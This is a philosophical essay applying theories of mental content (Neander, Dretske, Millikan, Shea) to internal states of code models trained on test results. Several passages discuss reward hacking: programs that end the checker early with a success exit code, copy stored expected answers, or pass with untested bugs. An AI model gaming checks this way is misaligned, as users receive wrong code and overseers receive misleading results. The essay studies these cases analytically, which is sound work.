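1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured S for producing R in response to N, it did so because responding to N was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

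The first condition gives the frog's state the content "small dark moving thing", because a frog's eye can't detect nutritional value. The second condition, the means clause, excludes the light, because frogs responded to the light as a way of responding to the fly, never the reverse.

The property C must also cause the response. Collier quotes Neander's phrase that the system responds to C-type events "in virtue of their C-ness". The toad's prey-detecting cells fire at a distasteful red earthworm that toads do not eat, so the cells respond to the worm-like shape and not to the property of being prey.

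On Neander's theory, a state's content can be separate from the benefit that made the state spread. The philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrates this with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps kimu avoid the snorf. On Neander's theory the state still means "red", because the absence of snorf never caused it. Similarly, reward can be the whole reason a state spread through a code model's training without being any part of what the state is about.

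### When the tests stay hidden

In single-turn training the model receives a request, writes a program and stops, and the checker then runs the hidden tests. Suppose some indicative state tends to occur while the model writes or rereads a good program. To find out what the state responds to, we can imagine changing one candidate at a time and ask whether the state would change too.

"Reward register set" and "checker returns success" are ruled out because neither event has happened when the state occurs. "These tests pass" is ruled out too. A finished program may already be one that would pass the hidden tests, but that depends partly on which tests they are. With a stricter suite, the same program might fail, even though the model would have read the same words and been in the same state.

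"User's intent met" fails in a similar way. If the user with gaps in the temperature readings had wanted the program to count the gaps as zeros, and had again not said so, the request and the state would have been the same. The user's intent affects the state only as far as the request expresses it.

Verdicts on earlier programs helped to produce the state by changing the weights. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) describes Dretske's distinction between a triggering cause, which sets off a piece of behaviour, and a structuring cause, which explains why this trigger came to have this effect. Past verdicts are structuring causes, so they don't determine the state's content on Neander's theory, which takes content from triggering causes.

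The remaining candidate is "program is correct". Whether a program is correct depends only on the program and the specification. The model reads the program, so if it also has the specification, from the request or from what it learned earlier, it has all the information that determines whether the program is correct. The frog, by contrast, has no access to a fly's nutritional value before swallowing it.

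One could object to the timing argument that people have thoughts about tomorrow, although, as Millikan and others point out, tomorrow has never caused any of them. A model might likewise have a state that predicts the checker's verdict. Neander can answer that her theory covers only perceptual states, and that a thought about tomorrow isn't one. The answer is fair, but it weakens the result for code models, because the order of events then shows only that the state does not *perceive* the verdict. The state could still predict it.

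### "Code that looks right"

A state could also respond to features that correct programs tend to have, such as familiar idioms, consistent names and a check for empty input. It would then be about code that looks right, just as the toad's state is about things that look like worms. The five candidates do not include this alternative to correctness.

Two kinds of program would help show whether a state responds to correctness or to tidiness. One is a tidy program with an error, such as the median program that goes wrong on lists of even length. The other is a correct program with odd names and a roundabout method. If the state occurs for the tidy program and not for the odd one, it responds to tidiness. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activations, can't distinguish correctness from tidiness if the correct programs in its training data were also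 the tidy ones.

Some models may do better than this by working out what the code does. Suppose that a model follows the median program through a list of four numbers, notices that it returns the higher of the two middle values, and leaves the state as a result. Selection could have favoured this sensitivity to the error, because in some tasks a hidden test would have caught it. The means clause does not help to choose between the two contents here. It ranks successive links in a causal chain, and looking right is not a link between correctness and the state, because a program's correctness does not cause its tidy appearance. So if the state responds partly to looks and partly to what the code does, both candidates satisfy the first condition and Neander's theory leaves them tied.

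It is also doubtful that correctness can be a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists, among the general objections to such theories, that they do not work for logical and mathematical relations. Correctness is such a relation between a program and a specification, and it covers inputs on which nobody will ever run the program. A defender could say that the model responds to whatever makes a program correct, such as a branch for even-length lists, but these features differ from task to task and have in common only that they make their programs correct.

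So on Neander's theory, "code that looks right" is a better candidate for the content than "program is correct" if the model judges code by how it looks, and the two are equally good candidates if the model partly works out what programs do.

Human vision poses a harder problem for the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Todd Ganson argues that we see how far away things are by using cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it. If our visual states are still about distance, a model's state could be about correctness even if it responded only to tidy code.

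On Collier's theory, a state has the content C if its function is to covary with C, whether or not C causes it. A barometer reading carries information about a storm in this sense because low pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Selection favours a state that covaries closely enough for the resulting behaviour to benefit the animal, even if another state would covary more closely. The toad's state then has two contents. "Worm-like" explains how the toad's visual system works, and "prey" explains why snapping is appropriate.

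For a code model, this theory readmits most of the candidate contents that Neander's theory excluded. Suppose that, of the eight median programs, the state occurs for the two correct ones and the three that fail on even-length lists. Given the state, the probability that a program is correct rises from 0.25 to 0.40, and the probability that it passes the tests rises from 0.75 to 1. The checker's verdict and the reward accompany passing, so their probabilities also rise to 1. The state therefore covaries more closely with these three proximal candidates than with correctness, and training kept it because of the reward. Collier can accept two contents for the toad because each explains something, but it is less clear that anyone should accept five for the code model.

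### When the model reads the results

A model trained as an agent runs tests and reads the output before it submits. Suppose for simplicity that it can run the same suite that will later grade it. When a line such as "4 passed" appears, a certain state occurs in the model, and it stops editing and submits. Training favours this state because models earn more reward if they stop when such a line appears but keep working when a test fails.

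Some of the candidates are now among the causes of the state. The program returns the expected outputs, the tests pass, the checker returns success, the line of text appears, and the model enters the state. Selection could have favoured a response to any of these. Unless the developers show the model its reward while it is working, "reward register set" still fails, because the software sets the register after the submission.

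"Program is correct" is a worse candidate for the state's content here than it was with hidden tests. The tests never run the program on even-length lists, so repairing or breaking its handling of them would leave the output at "4 passed", and the model would still enter the state. A model that judges code by reading it might respond to the change, but a state that responds only to the test results cannot.

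The means clause should move the content from the line of text, through the checker's verdict, to the tests passing. It works for the frog because responding to light never fed a frog unless a fly was there. In training, however, the reward follows the verdict. If a program ended the checker's process early with the exit code for success, the model was rewarded for responding to the verdict even though no test had passed. If this happened often enough, selection did not favour responding to the verdict *because* it was a means of responding to passing tests, and the clause only takes the content as far as "checker returns success". If it never happened, the clause can take the content to "these tests pass". The content of the state therefore depends on how often reward hacking succeeded during training.

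| Candidate | Hidden tests, single turn | Visible tests, model responds only to results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Reward register set" | excluded | excluded, unless the model sees its reward |
| "Checker returns success" | excluded | survives |
| "These tests pass" | excluded | survives if false verdicts played no part in selection |
| "Program is correct" | survives as far as the model works out what the code does | excluded |
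| "User's intent met" | excluded beyond what the request says | excluded |
| "Code that looks right" | survives | excluded |

Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether the means clause is consistent with Neander's basic idea that a state is about its normal cause. Without the clause, the state in the visible-test case could be about something as near in the causal chain as the line of text.

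### Many routes to one fact

Dretske tried to reach distal content in another way, using a strict sense of "indicate". A state R indicates a condition C only if P(C | R) = 1, given suitable background conditions, and R represents C if its function is to indicate C. C need not cause R, so a verdict's timing does not prevent an earlier state from representing it.

Under the strict definition, if false passes triggered a state during training, that state did not indicate correctness, so training can't have recruited it for indicating correctness. Buckner argues that this is one side of a dilemma. If indication has to be perfect during learning, the theory has no realistic account of the mistakes that learners constantly make. If it can be less than perfect, one state indicates many things to different degrees, and the theory no longer determines which of them is its content.

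Dretske's magnetic bacteria would still pose a problem even if indication were perfect, because giving them a second sense only turns the nearer candidate for the content into a disjunction, "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske's 1986 solution was to require that the creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same distal fact. Garson illustrates this in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* with a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can learn to detect them by smell too. The signs all have the snake in common, but the rat can always learn new ones, so no fixed disjunction of sights, sounds and smells gives the content of its state.

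The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the awkward consequence that creatures with only innate senses could never misrepresent anything. This problem matters less for a code model, because it learned everything it can do.

A code model meets the requirement fairly well. It can read a program, run it, reason about unusual inputs, or write a proof and have a proof checker confirm it. It can also start using other signs, such as a warning from a memory-error checker. These routes share no text, and a program can be proved correct without running any tests. That is good reason to think that a state that responds to all of them is about something beyond the evidence.

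Reading, running and proving a program all help to show that it is correct, and they also help to predict that the checker will return success. The checker's success is close to the training signal, but a model that is still writing must infer it as indirectly as it infers correctness.

A new route can separate correctness from the test verdict if it leads to one and not the other. A file of expected outputs leads only to the verdict, since a model can copy the answers. If training teaches the model to treat finding such a file as a good sign, then its signs are united by predicting success, and the reward tends to recruit whatever predicts success. The kangaroo rat is in a better position, because a smell unrelated to snakes doesn't help it avoid them. Developers can bring the model closer to the rat's position by making sure that every route to the verdict goes through the program's behaviour.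 That removes the clearest evidence against correctness as the content, though training would still reward the use of a route that shows only how the program behaves on likely test inputs.

### When learning stops

Barry Loewer objected that conditioning ends when an animal dies. The list of signs it has learned is then complete, which closes the disjunction that Dretske wanted to keep open. Loewer considered whether Dretske could count signs the animal could have learned, but was not sure that this works.

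The same objection applies to code models much sooner, because developers usually freeze the weights before they release a model. A model may therefore do most of its work after the learning that shaped its states has ended. If Loewer is right about dead animals, nothing more can be added to the list for a released model.

A model with frozen weights can still learn within a conversation. A user might explain that on this project the test tool prints a blue square when all the tests pass. The model has never seen this sign before, but from then on it treats a blue square as it would treat "4 passed". If a bug turns up after a blue square, the model may stop relying on the tool. It would then have gained and lost a route from the blue square to the state that "4 passed" produces, without any change in its weights.

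The weights fix how the model will respond to every possible conversation, so strictly speaking the full list of triggers was closed all along. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and can read 100,000 of them at once, there are 10^500,000 possible full-length inputs, which is a finite number. But hardly any of them occurred in training, so selection can't have favoured the state for responding to each one. Garson makes a related point about animals. The mechanism's function is to produce the state in response to whatever stimuli the learning process recruits, not in response to some finite set. On this view the function stays open-ended even after learning has stopped because the animal has died or the weights have been frozen.

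I find this more persuasive for the rat than for the model, because the model may get no reward in the conversation for being right about the blue square.

 The rat's learning ties new signs to snakes through encounters with snakes, while the model may take the user's word for it.

Open-endedness also makes it harder to say what an error is. *Naturalizing Semantics* (Slater 1990) argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to show that misrepresentation is possible. Suppose the test tool is broken and prints a blue square for every program, so that the model's state now occurs for bad programs. This is a mistake if the state is about correctness. But if any sign can join the list, the blue square could also count as one more route to a different fact, such as what the tool reports.

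Buckner's own theory bases content on the system's ability to find its mistakes. Roughly, a state is about whatever it tends to track better over time as the system learns from failed predictions. Suppose a model expects the median program to return 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 10], runs it, gets 3 and revises its opinion of the program. If it keeps making such checks on inputs that no test covers, its corrections lead towards "program is correct". If it revises its opinion only when a graded test fails, they lead towards "these tests pass". Unlike the theories based on past selection, this one can give different contents to two models with the same reward history. With frozen weights, though, the corrections last only as long as the conversation, and it is unclear whether that is long enough for Buckner's theory to apply.

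### One state for many ways of writing a program

Peter Schulte's solution starts from a problem for Neander's means clause. In his thought experiment, which Garson describes, certain insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads snap at them only when they are red, because toads need potassium. The potassium causes the redness, which causes the toad's state, so the means clause implies that the state is about potassium, but Neander wanted perceptual states to be about visible properties.

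Schulte relies instead on constancy mechanisms, which produce the same state from very different sensory inputs. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows. The normal cause of the state is the ball's actual size rather than any single retinal image. Schulte adds that the content must be the most natural (least disjunctive) normal cause, which excludes "this retinal image or that one or that one". If several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate of them, which in the thought experiment is the red speck.

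Code models could have something like perceptual constancy. A programmer can write the same median program with different names, as a loop or with a library function, in Python or in C. If a state occurs for all of these versions and disappears when a single changed character breaks the program, then no feature of the wording is its normal cause. "Code that looks right" would then resemble the disjunction of retinal images, and "program is correct" would be a much more natural cause. Of these theories, this one gives the most favourable result for correctness, provided that correctness can be a cause.

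Garson objects that Schulte has no separate reason to accept only constancy mechanisms, which work within a single sense, because Dretske had already given the same argument for any mechanism that turns many different inputs into one state. The restriction looks too narrow for code models, since it would cover reading a program in many forms but perhaps not a combination of reading it, running it and proving it correct. Garson also considers the naturalness condition ad hoc because it gives the right answer but does not follow from any deeper principle about content, whereas Dretske only observes that some creatures can learn new signs.

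Garson argues that the choice between "red speck" and "potassium-rich snack" has nothing to do with distance, because both describe the same insect and differ only in which property the state attributes to it. Likewise, "code that looks right" and "program is correct" describe the same program, while the checker's verdict and the reward register are events elsewhere. A solution to the distality problem might therefore show that the state is about the program without showing that it is about correctness.

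Schulte (2022) replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that these criticisms are misdirected and that Garson's Dretskean alternative fails instead. For code, the naturalness condition remains the weak point. "Passes whatever tests there are" is hardly more disjunctive than "program is correct", so a preference for natural contents does little to decide between them.

### Which link depends on which

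Fodor's own solution is asymmetric dependence. Suppose that horses cause a certain state and that cows on dark nights sometimes cause it too. The state is about horses if the cows' power to cause it depends on the horses' power to cause it, and not the reverse. Only the present dependencies matter, not selection, so it doesn't matter how the model was trained or whether its weights are frozen.

For a code model, the question is whether false passes would still trigger the state if correct programs did not. If the model judges programs by reading them, the obvious way to stop correct programs from triggering the state is to remove its response to the features they usually have. False passes have most of these features too, so they would also stop triggering it. If the model instead learned to notice the error with even-length lists, the false pass would stop triggering the state, but correct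 programs would still trigger it. The false pass's effect on the state therefore depends on the effect of correct programs, but not the reverse, so on this test the state's content is "program is correct".

But the same reasoning also supports "code that looks right". Correct programs trigger the state by looking right, so they would not trigger it if it did not respond to looks. If correct programs all looked strange, however, programs that looked right would still trigger it. The state's response to correctness therefore depends on its response to looks, and not the reverse. This is a version of a general worry about Fodor's theory, that it makes states about sensory stimulation instead of things in the world. Fodor gave two reasons for thinking that it does not, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge both in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

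Fodor has a better case when a model can detect correct code in several ways. If the model can also run programs and prove things about them, its state could still respond to correctness after it stopped responding to tidy code. But if a state responds only to test output, its content is again the message. A forged "4 passed" would trigger the state even if real passes produced a different message, while real passes would not trigger it without that message.

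Engineers can alter a model's internal connections in ways that nobody could alter a frog's, so they can test some of these dependencies experimentally. But there are many ways to stop correct programs from triggering a state. One could remove the model's response to tidy code, its ability to follow what a program does, or its grasp of the specification, and false passes might still trigger the state after one of these changes but not after another. Fodor's theory needs a reason to treat one of them as the relevant change, and the reason can't be that the state is about correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the recurring problem for causal theories, which tend to assume the notion of meaning they set out to explain.

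## Content as the condition on which acting on a state succeeds

Ruth Millikan holds that the content of a state is what has to be true for acting on the state to work, whereas causal theories fix content by what causes the state. For example, when a beaver (the producer of the signal) senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers (the consumers) dive for cover. Many splashes may be false alarms, but the splash means danger because diving helped beavers only when there was danger.

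A producer and a consumer can also be parts of one animal. In the frog, the visual system produces the state and the prey-catching system consumes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Millikan's method as looking at the past occasions on which the consumer helped systems of its kind to persist, and asking how the state had to match the world for this to happen. Snapping fed the frog only when there was food where it snapped, so the content is "frog food".

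Millikan calls the presence of food a Normal condition for the success of the frog's prey-catching system. The capital N marks a sense of the word that does not depend on how often the condition holds. If most snaps caught dirt, food would still be the Normal condition, because only the snaps that caught food fed the frog. Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* quotes a definition from Millikan in which the relevant explanation of a device's success is the least detailed one that works, and its conditions are "uniform over as large a number of historical cases as possible".

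Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that light from the fly does not belong in the content, even though it also played a part in every meal. He says we should take the occurrence of the state as given and ask what else the consumer needed. The light is excluded because it mattered only by leading to the state.

The same reply excludes "code that looks right", which causal theories struggled to do. Tidy names in a submitted program do not help it pass the tests. Unless the reward includes a score for style, looking right mattered only because it led to the state. However, consumer theories readmit candidates that Neander's theory excluded because of their timing. A condition for success need not cause the state, so it can be a later event, such as the checker returning success on hidden tests.

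### The consumer in a code model

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which works on the activations from the layer below, and it writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. An internal state could have several consumers:

- **Later layers** turn the state into a choice of the next token.
- **The processing of later tokens** can draw on activations from earlier in the text. A state that occurs when the model finishes reading a program can therefore affect whether it submits that program hundreds of tokens later.
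- **The tool-running loop** is ordinary software that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the output.

The loop is a poor candidate for the consumer because it reads the model's commands but never its activations. Training also leaves the loop unchanged, whereas Millikan's producers and consumers have adapted to each other. Training does adjust the model's earlier and later layers together. Millikan sometimes treats the producer and the consumer as one system at two different times, which fits a model that draws on its own earlier activations.

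Suppose the consumer is whatever in the model determines whether it keeps editing or submits. Training kept this mechanism because it led to rewards, but its function could be to stop when the program is correct or to stop when the program will pass the tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about the frog, whose motor system could have the function of turning it towards food or towards small dark moving things. Identifying the consumer therefore moves the problem from the state's content to the consumer's function, and we have to appeal to the Normal conditions to solve it.

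### The argument for correctness

A defender of "program is correct" can argue as follows:

1. Training kept the stopping mechanism because submitting when the state occurred earned rewards.
2. These submissions earned rewards because the programs passed their tests.
3. Most of the programs passed because they were correct.
4. So correctness belongs to the Normal explanation of the mechanism's success.
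5. The content of a state is the condition in the Normal explanation that the state has to match.
6. So the content of the state is "program is correct".

The first two premises describe training on test results. The third is reasonable because, over thousands of tasks with hidden tests, handling every case is a way to pass. Correctness therefore helps to explain why the model's programs kept passing, even though each program had to be right only on the tested inputs.

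The step to the fourth line is harder to defend. Only food has ever nourished a frog, so food was present at every success. But a false pass earns the reward even though the program is incorrect. If the Normal condition has to hold in as many past successes as possible, a single false pass is enough to favor "these tests pass" over "program is correct".

There are two replies. The first is that Artiga quotes another phrase of Millikan's, which describes a Normal explanation as a "preponderant explanation" of past successes and so seems to allow exceptions. The second is that a condition should explain success without merely restating it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, excludes "something that will promote fitness" from the frog's content for this reason. The same reason rules out "reward register set", which restates that the submission earned a reward. It is a weaker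 reason to exclude "these tests pass", because passing is an earlier event that causes the reward.

### When false passes earn the reward

If the argument depends on most rewarded programs being correct, it matters how many are. Suppose that a test suite passes every correct program and catches 90% of wrong ones. If a proportion *p* of the programs are correct, the proportion of passing programs that are correct is

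p / (p + 0.1(1 − p)).

If half of the programs are correct, this comes to 0.5/0.55, or 91%. The same suite gives very different results on easier and harder tasks.

| Programs that are correct | Passing programs that are correct | Passing programs that are false passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91% | 99% | 1% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 19% | 70% | 30% |
| 1.1% | 10% | 90% |

At 1%, a defender can treat the false passes as luck. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way and drinks. Its belief was still false and did not do its job, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Similarly, when a model submits a program with a bug that no test happens to reach, the model gets its reward, but the state that led it to submit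 was mistaken.

If 30% of the rewarded programs are false passes, it matters why they pass. The median program that sorts the list and always returns a single value from it passes for much the same reason as the correct program, since both return the middle value of an odd-length list. If all the false passes are like this, the common explanation of success is something like "right on the usual inputs". A program that stores the expected answers passes for an unrelated reason. If all the false passes are like that, correctness is still the main explanation, but it had nothing to do with a large part of the mechanism's success.

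When false passes make up 90% of the rewarded programs, the argument for correctness fails, because false passes supply most of the success that the Normal explanation has to explain. A defender might point out that a function can go unfulfilled most of the time. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, and fertilising an egg is still their function. Papineau also imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm mostly at clouds and aeroplanes. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up at a cloud gains a monkey nothing. These examples do not rescue the argument, because false passes earn exactly as much reward as correct programs.

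Counting programs can also understate how much false passes matter. Suppose seven of eight programs correctly solve an easy task and pass, while only one of eight passes a hard task, and it does so by storing the answers. Under GRPO, each correct program gets an advantage of +0.38 and the false pass gets +2.65. The false pass is one of eight rewarded programs but receives half of the total positive advantage.

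The rate can also change during training. A model might write programs that try to solve the tasks for weeks and then discover how to read the expected answers. Some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function, because a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. On that view, the content of the state could change from "program is correct" to "these tests pass" late in the same training run.

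### Conditions that creep into the content

Even without false passes, Millikan's method may include too many conditions in the content. Neander's example is a male hoverfly that chases females. Chasing a female contributed to later generations only if she was fertile and survived to lay eggs, and those eggs hatched into fertile offspring. As Bergman quotes the objection, the male would then misrepresent if he chased an infertile female or one that a bat was about to eat.

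A submission earned a reward only if the program was correct and the test machine did not crash. Millikan can reply that the machine's not crashing is not part of the content, because content includes only conditions that vary with the state. A working machine is equally necessary whether the model judges a program good or bad, so it is a background condition, like oxygen for the frog. The reply has to apply to each part of the content separately, because the combined condition "correct and no crash" does vary with the state.

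It is less effective against a time limit. A correct program that runs too slowly earns no reward, and speed differs from program to program, so "correct and fast enough for the checker" seems a better statement of the Normal condition than "program is correct". This content is not absurd, but it includes a requirement that comes only from the checker if the specification sets no time limit.

Millikan also answers the hoverfly objection by requiring that the producer have some way of making the state match its content. A male hoverfly's eyes receive no signs of fertility, so fertility is not part of the content. Martínez replies that the state does carry information about fertile females, because most females are fertile. A code model's state likewise carries information about whether the program is correct and the test machine does not crash. Suppose that half of the programs are correct,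 that the state occurs for all of these and for a tenth of the wrong ones, and that the machine crashes on 1% of runs. The probability of "correct and no crash" is 49.5% overall and 90% when the state occurs, although the model receives no signs of whether the machine will crash.

### What a component does on its own

Papineau limits the creep with Neander's idea that a component has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we analyse the larger system into its parts. The heart helps to circulate oxygen, but its specific function is to pump blood, because it has still done its part if the lungs fail. Likewise, the frog's prey-catching system has done its part once it has caught a flying insect, even if the frog can't swallow or digest it. So Papineau gives the frog's state the content "flying insect".

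The appeal to specific function rules out the two candidate contents closest to the reward, "checker returns success" and "reward register set". If a model submits a good program but the checker crashes, or the training software stores the wrong number, the stopping mechanism has still performed its specific function, because those two outcomes depend on other components.

It works less well against "these tests pass". When a program with an untested bug passes, every component may have worked as it should, so the result gives no reason to say that the stopping mechanism's part was to submit correct programs rather than passing ones. Bergman raises a similar problem for the frog. No other system in the frog checks that the insects are not poisonous, so there seems to be no reason to exclude *non-poisonous* from the specific function of catching flying insects. In the same way, if no other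 part of the model checks that a program is fast enough for the test machine, speed may belong to the stopping mechanism's specific function after all.

### The kimu and a state with many uses

Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which like red things and climb a hill each morning to see them, and so avoid predators called snorf. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu's inner state means "fewer snorf this way" and not "red". She argues that a condition can be part of a state's content without causing the state, because otherwise a tortoise could not represent something as food. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's interpretation by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But Pietroski points out that if someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join the snorf, which is hard to explain if their state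 is about the absence of snorf.

A code model could be in the kimu's position if its state responds only to tidy code and tidy programs in training were usually correct. On Millikan's theory, the state can still be about correctness. If a user gives the model a broken program with tidy names, the model will submit it, just as the kimu walk up to the flag.

Papineau replies that Pietroski's story leaves out what else the kimu can do. If their state only takes them away from snorf, there is nothing very wrong with saying it is about snorf. If they could also use it to find apples or avoid blood, its content would have to be a condition that made all these activities succeed, and "red" might well be that condition.

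This suggests a better argument for correctness, because a code model may use one state for several purposes. Suppose the model writes a median function as part of a larger program. The state that occurs when the function has come out well may lead the model to stop editing it, call it from other parts of the program, and look elsewhere for the bug when the whole program fails. The function's own tests use only odd-length lists, but the rest of the program may give it lists of any length. For all three uses to succeed, the function has to be right on inputs its own tests never cover. The content "these tests pass" explains why it was safe to submit the function, but not why it was safe to build on it.

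This argument is limited because the larger program's tests still determine the reward. If those tests never give the function an even-length list, it can be wrong on such lists without reducing the reward. Multiple uses therefore shift the content from passing one suite towards correctness only to the extent that they add new inputs. They also help only if the same state guides all of these decisions.

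### How often a state is true and what it is worth when true

In Martínez's trade-off, the frog's state is true more often if its content is "small dark moving thing", but each true state is worth more if its content is "frog food".

To apply this to code, take 200 programs, half of them correct, and the suite that catches 90% of wrong programs. All 100 correct programs pass, and so do 10 wrong ones. Suppose the state occurs for exactly these 110 programs, the model submits only those, and each earns a reward of 1. Suppose also that a correct program is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one nothing.

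| Content of the state | How often it is true | Average reward when true | Average value to the user when true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "These tests pass" | 110 out of 110 | 1 | 0.91 |
| "Program is correct" | 100 out of 110 | 1 | 1 |

Martínez measures a state's contribution by adding what it yields when its content is true to what it yields when its content is false. With "these tests pass" as the content, the contribution per program is 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. With "program is correct" as the content, correct programs contribute 0.5 × 1 and false passes contribute 0.05 × 1, which again totals 0.55, so the choice of content does not affect the total, as with the frog.

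But the code model's case has no such trade-off. "Frog food" was true less often but worth more when true. "Program is correct" is also true less often, but it earns no more reward when true. "These tests pass" is therefore at least as good on both measures, in terms of what training selected for. Correctness is worth more only if we count its value to the user, which did not affect the reward. A high content, chosen as in the frog's case because it accounts for the benefit, would therefore be about the tests or the reward rather than the program's quality.

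### Why many tests pass together

Martínez thinks it is a mistake to choose one candidate from the hierarchy. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a mechanism that switches on near round orange things, most of which are peaches. On his view, the mechanism's content should be "peach", because peach reproduction keeps the properties of being orange, round and nutritious together. Philosophers call such a group of properties, together with the process that maintains it, a homeostatic property cluster.

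The recipe starts with a few of the properties that helped the mechanism to persist. The next step is to identify the process that keeps these properties together and add everything else that it keeps with them. If several processes qualify, the recipe uses the one whose cluster is contained in all the others. Without this restriction, a process that regulated the whole planet could make the Earth's iron core part of what the creature represents.

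For a model that runs visible tests, the initial properties might be a line saying "4 passed" and the reward. The testing software makes these occur together, but it does not make correctness on untested inputs occur with them. With hidden tests, the properties might be having a branch for even-length lists and passing the tests. These occur together because the test author and the model both worked from the specification, a process that also tends to produce correct programs. But a cluster can have imperfect members, as a peach that lacks nutrients is still a peach. A sincere attempt at the median function with one bug may still belong to the cluster, in which case the state would be accurate about an incorrect program.

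Artiga objects that Martínez's recipe does not exclude patterns of light on the retina, because it makes no use of consumers. He also objects that properties such as redness may not form clusters. Artiga instead starts with the properties in Millikan's Normal explanation and selects the one that best explains why the others occur together. For a dragonfly that eats only mosquitoes, these properties include being small, being able to fly and being nutritious. Being a mosquito explains all three, and none of them explains the others, so the content is "mosquito".

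Correctness does well by this standard because it explains why a program passes each of several tests, whereas passing one test does not explain passing another. If half of all programs passed each of four tests and the results were unrelated, only one program in sixteen would pass all four. In practice many more do, because some programs are correct. Their correctness also explains why they would pass a fifth test that nobody has written yet.

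Correctness, however, can be the content only if it is already in the Normal explanation, and the false passes put that in doubt. Correctness may also summarise the passes more than it explains them, because being right on four lists is simply part of being right on all lists, whereas being a mosquito involves processes that produce wings. Stored answers explain why four tests pass together, too. Artiga accepts that a dragonfly with several kinds of prey represents something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper". By the same reasoning, a model that often earned its reward by copying answers would have a state about "a correct program or a copy of the answers", a disjunction of the kind the theory was supposed to avoid.

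Shea questions whether a state's content is the property that explains why the others occur together. In Shea's example, a rainforest frog spawns in small pools of water, nearly all of them inside pitcher plants, which it finds by their look, smell and usual locations. The plant explains why these signs go together, but spawning succeeds if there is water, and a pool outside a plant would do just as well. Shea therefore takes the state that guides the frog to be about water. When a code model is trained on test results, correctness corresponds to the plant, and passing the tests corresponds to the water. Correctness explains why the signs of a good program go together, but any program that passes earns the reward.

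### Outcomes that feedback has stabilised

Shea's own account starts from the tasks that a system performs. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances. And past outcomes of that kind must have stabilised the behaviour, through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by keeping the organism alive. (Shea also allows deliberate design to take the place of this history, but sets it aside when explaining where content first comes from.)

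Learning can create a task function that is bad for the learner. A rat can learn to press a lever that sends current straight into its brain's reward centres. This does nothing for its survival or reproduction, but on Shea's account, delivering the current becomes one of the rat's task functions because feedback stabilised the behaviour. By the same reasoning, if a code model was repeatedly rewarded for ending the checker's process early, making the checker return success could become one of its task functions, whatever its developers wanted.

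A state gets its content from the correlations that directly explain how the system performs its tasks. The frog's state is about flies, even though it correlates more closely with a pattern on the retina, because the pattern helps to explain how the frog catches flies only by correlating with flies. A closer correlation therefore doesn't always determine content. The code model's state accompanied passing in 110 cases out of 110 and correctness in only 100, but that difference doesn't count against the view that the state is about correctness.

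The result depends on the model's task. If the task is to write correct programs, the state's correlation with correctness directly explains the model's success. If the task is to write programs that pass the tests, the state's correlation with passing directly explains that success, and correctness matters only because correct programs pass.

The robustness condition offers a way to tell these tasks apart. If we replace each test suite with a new one that follows the same specification, a model that writes correct programs will keep passing, while a program that stores the old answers will fail. Passing the new suites wouldn't establish correctness as the task, though, because a model might write a correct program when it can, and find and copy the new answers when it can't. Its programs would then pass in both circumstances but be correct in only one, so passing would be its more robust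 outcome. If another model wrote correct programs even when it could easily have copied the answers, correctness would be robust too. Shea's other condition would still require that correct programs, and not just passing ones, had stabilised the model's behaviour.

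## Content as the outcome that reinforces behaviour

Most of the states considered so far represent facts about a program. A code model also keeps editing and running its program until something makes it stop, and a directive state may drive this work. Shea's task functions come close to giving the content of such a state, but they belong to the whole system, and a model could have a task without any inner state that represents it.

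On the simplest theory of desire, an organism desires p if it is disposed to act so as to bring about p (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Desire*, 2009). This implies that someone with a stutter wants to stutter. A code model that reliably submits good programs is disposed to bring about passing tests, a verdict of success and a reward, and also to use electricity, so it would desire all of these. The usual repair requires that the organism be disposed to do whatever it *believes* will bring about p. That excludes the electricity if the model has no beliefs about it. But the content of the model's aims then depends on the content of its beliefs, which is still in dispute.

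### How beliefs and desires fix each other

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey suggested that the content of a belief depends on what makes the actions based on it succeed. Roughly, a chicken believes that a caterpillar is poisonous if it avoids the caterpillar and avoiding it is useful just when it is poisonous. Jamie Whyte developed this idea into a theory known as success semantics. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, sets out its two main rules, which are roughly these:

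- A belief is true in the situation that would be enough for the actions it causes to fulfil the desires behind them.
- A desire's fulfilment is whatever the actions it causes must bring about if the beliefs behind them are true.

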